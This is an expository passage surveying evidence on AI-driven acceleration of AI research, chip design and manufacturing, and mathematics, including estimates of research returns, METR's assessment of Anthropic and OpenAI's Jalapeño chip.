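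Even if the loop crossed the threshold, weak links and ceilings could push it back below the threshold. If AI can improve only one of two procedures that each use half of the training compute, overall efficiency can at most double. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary "growth spurts" very likely.

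### How strong are the returns to research?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Forethought, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | What improved | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
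| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The range around Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r includes both a singularity and slowing growth. With full automation, no overlap penalty and the same starting speed, the growth equation from the first section gives a growth exponent of about 1.17 and a singularity after six years when r is 1.2. When r is 3.6, the exponent is about 1.7 and the singularity comes in under a year and a half. When r is 0.4, there is no acceleration, and each doubling takes much longer than the one before.

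These estimates divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, or use a more elaborate version of the same comparison. In Tadepalli's estimate, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four sources. The only one that concerns how efficiently models run, which determines how many AI researchers a computer can support, would give about 1.4 by itself. If we use the 8-month figure for training language models instead, its interval of 5 to 14 months gives values of r from 1.9 down to 0.7, so the uncertainty in this one growth rate is enough to move r across the dividing line.

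The measure of research effort is also flawed. Companies publish how many people they employ, but not how many do research. Counting only staff also leaves out the computers used for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the number of staff, so including chips would lower r.

It's also unclear how much past progress would have happened with a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best-known improvements help mainly when a company also has more computing power.

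Better data accounts for much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by current standards, and the test scores were noisy. But if the same is true of large models, AI systems doing research would miss the larger source of progress if they only redesigned the network. They would also have to filter text or build new training tasks, which AI can at least partly do.

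The estimates of r for language models may be too low. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of this number have typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates the computing power used to train a model will underestimate how efficient its algorithms are, and so underestimate r.

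### Anthropic's progress doubled in speed

The best outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

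METR tracked progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

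METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. In informal polls, however, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but weak links could explain such a gap. By the formula in the first section, doing slightly less than half of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole 1.8 times as fast.

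The polls would matter more if they were reliable. The twelvefold figure was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with an older model. If the newer model scored less than four or five points higher than the older one on the Epoch index, a doubling would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR pointed out that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually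 slow. The result also depends partly on models the public has not seen. Anthropic's own estimate, which left out the newest of these, was 1.7.

Still, several informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi.

A doubling is strong evidence of a speed-up, but a one-off gain from new tools would look the same. Changes in method have produced similar gains before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier acceleration around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, though a fourth measure, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration. To establish feedback, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising as the models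 improve.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems or being useful.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. In an analysis of these figures for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The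 usual scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction requires a larger increase in computing power.

OpenAI attributes this acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, so most of it apparently did not come from the feedback loop. OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to designing its most recent models, so automation's share may be rising.

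The ratio of 7.1 is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models still improved enormously through reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index, while o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Part of the break in 2026 may therefore reflect renewed progress in pretraining at OpenAI, after a period when most of its progress came from elsewhere.

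The measurements are open to doubt too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the score, and that the sample of code is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. But the measure could understate progress. No model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI expects that as the loss approaches its unknown minimum, small reductions will correspond to larger gains in ability.

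### How much research AI completes alone

OpenAI has also recorded how often its AI agents finish real research tasks without human help. The futurist Ramez Naam reports the figures for the first seven months of 2026 in an essay published before the November data. The agents succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and reached 80% reliability only for tasks of up to about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark of programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80% reliability for tasks of three hours.

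According to OpenAI's November update, its agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also uses data up to October but finds that the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than forecasters had expected. These findings are compatible because an agent can become twice as likely to finish a difficult task and still fail at it more often than not.

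Reliability matters because research consists of many tasks in a row. An agent that succeeds at each task 86% of the time gets through ten without help only 22% of the time. This is a good argument that AI could not run a laboratory alone in 2026, but it is little evidence of how much AI speeds up a laboratory staffed by people. Someone who has to step in on one short task in seven still saves a lot of time, and METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from AI used as an assistant.

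### Experiments need computers

If the number of computers stayed fixed, ten times as many AI researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how companies responded when the cost of researchers changed relative to the cost of computing power. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Extra AI researchers are useless once the computers are busy if no substitution is possible, and the loop stops. Easy substitution would let researchers plan more carefully and run fewer tests.

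Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power, the same computers can run twice as many such experiments. Training runs could also become shorter, which would reduce the generation time. This helps with ideas that people can test on a model of fixed quality, but not with ideas that need testing on a large part of the available hardware, because such a test uses the same share of the computers however good the algorithms are.

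The finding that algorithms improved faster for large models makes this problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute. They also suggest that companies might get around this by finding different algorithms if their compute stopped growing. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work best with a fixed amount.

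The evidence from November does not settle the question. METR saw no major obstacle in computing power, algorithms or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Anthropic was not working with fixed computing power either. Kaplan stresses the contribution of algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

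### Too many researchers at once

The usual growth equation includes a penalty for overlapping work but no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

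AI research has similar constraints. Some computations have to wait for the results of others, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten the sequence. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds another requirement to the loop. The methods that let researchers work in parallel have to improve as well, and there are three possible outcomes:

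- If these methods improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later and builds up more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and then stops raising it.

An r above 1 would then no longer guarantee an explosion, but an r below 1 would still rule one out if inputs stayed fixed.

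Trammell also gives the main replies. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results at once, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. AI researchers could also become more capable, not just more numerous. Copies with the same biases tend to miss the same ideas, but developers may learn to make them more varied.

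The article appeared in July 2026, and the later evidence is barely relevant to it. The objection concerns enormous numbers of automated researchers, but Anthropic's speed-up came from AI that assisted its staff. Trammell proposes testing the objection directly by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, which would show where extra agents begin to duplicate work.

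### More copies or better copies

In the simplest models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative is to divide research into tasks and treat improvements in capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

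An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI take over more tasks, but the same number of AI workers has to cover all of them.

The r of 1.07 in the table is the estimate for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half of the time. The length of these tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software explains about 46% of the growth. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people still had to do half of the work, the next two doublings would reduce their share to 20% and then to 8%. The resulting r for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

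Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, efficiency alone prevented an explosion, and in 7% capability alone did. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The speed of efficiency gains mattered more in these draws than all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

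The paper is dated 27 October, before the November and December disclosures. Kaplan's account suggests that efficiency has grown faster than outsiders thought, which makes an explosion more likely in this model. OpenAI's task data suggest the opposite for capability, since the estimate of 3.45 assumes that AI advances as quickly on real research as on METR's benchmark. There is a wide margin for error, however, because with the other inputs unchanged, capability would become an obstacle only if the task length took more than about 15 months to double. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it does not resolve the objection from the previous sections.

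### Is the loop far too weak, or about to take off?

Naam expects extremely fast progress but thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this would mean that their three factors multiply to between 0.1 and 0.2. Their own estimate is about 0.56, which would need to rise only 1.8-fold to reach 1. Both estimates predate METR's assessment and rest on data from a period when AI's contribution was growing quickly.

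Naam's strongest evidence is the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real research tasks, and the figures up to October leave much of that gap in place. The gap is a reason not to expect full automation very soon. But AI research could accelerate without full automation if each improvement in AI raised research productivity by enough. The best evidence on whether it does is the doubled pace in METR's data, which became public only after Naam had made his estimate. That doubling would be hard to explain if AI had contributed almost nothing to the pace of research, but the loop could still fall short of sustaining itself.

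The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), dated 13 November, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The essay draws on METR's assessment but predates OpenAI's record of pretraining loss.

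The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing at school problems to solving famous open ones in about two years. It did so by persisting and combining ideas from distant areas, but it has not shown much ability to ask new questions or invent new theories. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. Patel cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of an overlooked idea. Researchers published it in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people already had what they needed to invent it two years earlier. OpenAI makes a similar case and considers an "avalanche" of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

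AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens the comparison between them, as OpenAI acknowledges. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one. Agents have also struggled to keep improving methods that people have already refined. In July, METR had six AI models work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The best of them were cheaper than human experts only up to a budget of about $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

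Patel's argument is more convincing for a burst of progress than for a self-sustaining acceleration. If people have overlooked many simple improvements, AI could find them in a year or two. Those improvements would make AI better at research, but only harder ones would remain. The pace would keep rising only if the better AI found the harder improvements faster than the earlier AI found the simple ones.

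## Designing and manufacturing computer chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers can use only the computers that already exist. Two other feedback loops would give them more and better computers. In one, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them, and the new chips run more AI. In the other, robots and automated plants produce more chips. Both loops are slower than the software loop because each cycle has to produce a physical object. But in the estimates above, research on chips has had higher returns than research in any other field.

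### Three loops compared

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares how much the two hardware loops and the software loop could each increase effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and engineering at AI companies | Research and design at chip companies | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories |
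| Main delay | About 3 months to train a model | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | Years to build new factories |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room before the ceiling | About 12 orders of magnitude | About 6 | About 5, or 14 with all of the sun's energy |

The chip companies include Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The percentages are very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

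Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order of the columns. AI companies can record their own programmers' work and train models on it, whereas much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from one specialist to the next inside other companies, and chipmaking experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots. If the software loop took off first, the much better AI it produced could shorten the delays in hardware. If the software loop stalled, the hardware loops could still produce an explosion, but later and more gradually.

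### Where the percentages come from

The 50% figure for software reflects estimates of r, the returns to research, that range from below 1 to above 1. For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5 for computing power per dollar. Each doubling of research inputs would therefore multiply computing power per dollar by about 32, not by five as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests.

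AI would replace only the thinking, which Forethought takes to be 60% of the inputs, so r falls to 3. Forethought then raises it to about 6, because better chips let companies train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. It lowers r to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and then lowers it further, by an unstated amount, because experts think current chip technology is near its limits. The increase from 3 to 6 is the most speculative step. Without it, r before the final reduction would be about 2, which is still above the dividing line.

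In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so r is about 1 even if technology doesn't improve. Better robots would raise r, and scarce raw materials would lower it, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but it could be slight.

The loops also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be higher, about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. The lower estimates make sense because one fact could weaken several loops at once. For example, more computing power might stop making AI more capable, or greater intelligence might not help research much.

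### How far hardware could improve

The ceiling for chip technology comes from Landauer's limit. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because sixteen bits go in, eight come out, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. That allows up to about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude fewer. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle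 exceed this limit.

Chips of the present kind would stop far short of this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, modelled CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all processors. Such a chip spends energy on switching its transistors and on charging the wires between them. The energy that the wires need for one operation is

E = C × L × N × V²

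where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts this energy to a quarter, but a transistor needs some minimum voltage to switch reliably. The central estimate for the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The plausible range is 50 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, a few atoms across.

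A 200-fold gain takes fewer than eight doublings, or about 15 years if efficiency doubled every two years. An accelerating loop would get there sooner, and further gains would then require another kind of chip.

The ceiling for chip production depends on energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use a hundred times that share. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases could give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

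The estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software is the least certain of the three. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning, and Forethought projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, five orders of magnitude more. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10, giving a range of 9 to 15 with 12 at the middle. Replacing 10^29 with 10^26, Kaplan's upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would lower the estimate to about 9.

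### What AI does in chip design

Engineers start designing a chip by choosing its architecture, or overall plan. They write code that describes the circuits, check it in simulations, and turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires. Then they send the layout to the factory, a step called tapeout.

Layout was one of AI's first successes in this process. Google's AlphaChip learns by trial and error to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip produces layouts in hours, while people would need weeks or months, and Google used it for three generations of its own AI chips. People still designed the circuits that AlphaChip arranged.

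Language models have since been used to write and verify circuit code, which a simulator can test quickly. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three companies that dominate chip design software, all sell AI agents for this work. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collected their claims, which show smaller speed-ups for broader tasks. Cadence advertises cutting one round of validation from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claims to double the speed of the whole process from specification to verified code, which takes a team four to six months, and to make it up to five times faster in select cases. Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reported gains of 10% to 30% in writing the code. All of these figures come from the sellers or their customers.

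Layout is harder to speed up. One run of a layout program can take days or weeks, so an agent gets few attempts. The agent also has to trade off speed, power and area instead of passing a simple test. Faster chips can shorten some of the waiting, which creates a small feedback loop within hardware. Nvidia now runs two verification programs on its new Vera processors, where they are 1.5 times as fast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

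Better tools have not made chips more likely to work the first time. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* describes an industry survey in which only 5% of respondents in 2026 had a chip that was ready after one round of manufacturing, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who leads the survey, warned against blaming a single cause. As long as most designs need another round of manufacturing, faster design removes only part of the delay.

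### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI built to run language models, is the best-documented case of AI helping to design its own hardware. The company took nine months to go from the first circuit code to tapeout, when a finished design is sent for manufacturing. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the standard used to be 18 months to two years.

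AI was not the only reason for the speed. The chip company Broadcom did much of the physical design, and it often reuses its circuits from one customer's chip in another's (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). OpenAI's team also avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips. The measured time also depends on the starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip in OpenAI's laboratory, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tapeout.

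The gains in the circuits are easier to attribute to AI. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Tom's Hardware) reports that AI improved one type of multiplier by 56% over the human design and a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers by 21%. The larger units for matrix arithmetic became only 10% smaller. A later revision of the whole chip raised performance per watt by up to 25%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that came from AI.

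OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as leading Nvidia systems on three public language models. Most of this advantage probably comes from specialisation, because people chose an architecture just for running models, while Nvidia's chips also have to train them. In November, OpenAI reported that the same AI methods had brought significant gains on hardware from AMD, another chip designer.

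The project also shows roughly how long one turn of the chip technology loop takes. Design work began in mid-2024, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026, about 30 months later. The stage from circuit code to tapeout took nine of those months, so even if AI had finished it overnight, the project would still have taken about 21 months. Going by Shan and colleagues' dates, tapeout was in late 2025. The first chips came back from the factory in May 2026, so manufacturing took roughly half a year.

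AI can shorten some of the other stages. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) describes a test in which AI tuned a program for the new chip, raising the program's performance from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical maximum in about 40 hours. The engineers began the project with the model o3 and ended it with early versions of GPT-6 Astra, so AI went through several generations in the time it took to develop one generation of hardware.

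Ho doubts that OpenAI will immediately repeat the nine-month sprint. The necessary technology would not be ready, and replacing a fleet of chips with ones that are 2% better is not worth the trouble. So designers who work faster soon have to wait for better manufacturing.

A start-up called Architect Labs went further in automating design. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and the company says AI did the rest of the design and verification in less than two weeks. But as of early autumn 2026, Redwood existed only as a prototype on a reprogrammable chip. Its claimed advantage over an Nvidia product was a projection for a version that no factory had made.

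### Better manufacturing and more factories

Transistor counts have grown mostly because manufacturers learned to make transistors smaller. The use of AI for this is only beginning. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* describes agents that simulate manufacturing processes and prepare masks, the stencils for printing circuits. Synopsys planned to make them generally available by the end of 2026, with people still approving the important steps. Such simulations can rule out bad ideas cheaply, but engineers still have to test a new process on real silicon.

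A new chip design takes time to spread even after it is finished. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips grows at the same rate, a year's production equals everything made before it, so a new design needs about a year to make up half of the stock. A company can benefit sooner by reserving the newest chips for its most important work.

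Making more chips eventually requires more factories. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Such a factory needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that makes them. Robots could speed up the final assembly of a factory fairly soon, but they would take much longer to automate the whole supply chain, which includes the machines that make the parts for ASML's machines.

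AI chips have other bottlenecks. When a language model writes an answer, how fast the chip can read its memory often matters more than how fast it calculates. Jalapeño carries 232 gigabytes of fast memory, a kind that comes from only three large manufacturers. Other factories then have to package the memory and processor together with very fine connections. Electricity also limits how many chips can run. Each Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, so a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run at most 1.4 million of them, with nothing left for cooling or networks.

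The supply of AI chips has still grown very fast. 80,000 Hours estimates that annual production has roughly doubled each year. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown faster, by the 3.3-fold a year mentioned earlier, partly because newer chips are more powerful. This growth comes mostly from spending, but AI contributes by earning revenue that companies can spend on more chips. AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. This is weak evidence that the loop sustains itself, since better software also raised revenue and investors paid for many of the chips.

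The supply chain also determines who could take part in a hardware-driven explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States, which has most AI chips. Improving chip technology would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any of them could slow it down. Large-scale production would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

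### High returns and slow experiments

An r of 5 is far higher than most estimates for AI software, but it counts spending on laboratories as well as researchers. Forethought corrects for this by multiplying r by 0.6, which implies that a hundred times as many researchers with the same equipment would provide about 16 times as much research effort. That is plausible if they can replace many physical experiments with simulations or choose their experiments much better. But if every new idea still needs its own test in a factory, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for machines, and r could fall below 1.

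Forethought's estimate can tolerate large errors of this kind, because an r of 4 would have to fall by three-quarters to reach the dividing line. The time each chip generation takes and the ceiling on efficiency are harder to overcome. Suppose AI made chip research so productive that every two years brought a new generation ten times as efficient as the last. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but AI software could go through several generations in the same two years. Chips would also use up the 200-fold improvement left in current technology in less than five years. To continue towards Landauer's limit, researchers would need to replace the CMOS transistor, and the r of 5 comes mostly from decades in which they could keep shrinking it.

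## Mathematics

Mathematics needs no factories and hardly any experiments, so it mostly avoids the delays that dominate chip development. In July 2025, the best AI models could solve competition problems for secondary-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The acceleration is easier to see in mathematics than in any other science, but most of it seems to come from better models, and less from new theorems making later ones easier to prove.

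### Cheap attempts and automatic checks

An attempt at a proof requires only computing time, and a failed attempt does no damage. In August 2026 an OpenAI model solved or made progress on ten well-known problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of generating the necessary text at roughly $2,000 for all ten.

Proofs are also easy to check if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author has to define an even number as 2k for some whole number k, call the two numbers 2a and 2b, and derive 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the author intended, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) explains.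 For a famous problem, the risk of such a mismatch is small, because people can read the few lines of the statement even when the proof has millions.

Automatic checking also helps train models. In an early system, OpenAI had a model search for Lean proofs, added the successful ones to its training data, and had the improved model try harder statements. Newer models usually reason in ordinary mathematical language and translate the finished argument into Lean. They also reason for much longer. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes OpenAI's success in 2025 to letting the model reason for hours instead of seconds.

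Amateurs worked out some of the practical tricks. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, used GPT-5.2 on unsolved problems. The model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Price also gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had a workable solution. OpenAI later did something similar on a large scale. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), its prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

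### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That October, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind more than a thousand. GPT-5 had only found published solutions, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a minor Erdős problem about divisibility, and nobody found an earlier proof.

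The first result of historical importance, a disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, came on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid has almost 2n such pairs, and better arrangements have slightly more. He conjectured that the number could never grow as fast as n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements for which it does. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. People substantially improved the result within weeks.

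In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was about polynomial maps, which move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere (more precisely, if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), another polynomial map reverses it. Checking a counterexample involves calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this takes very little time, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

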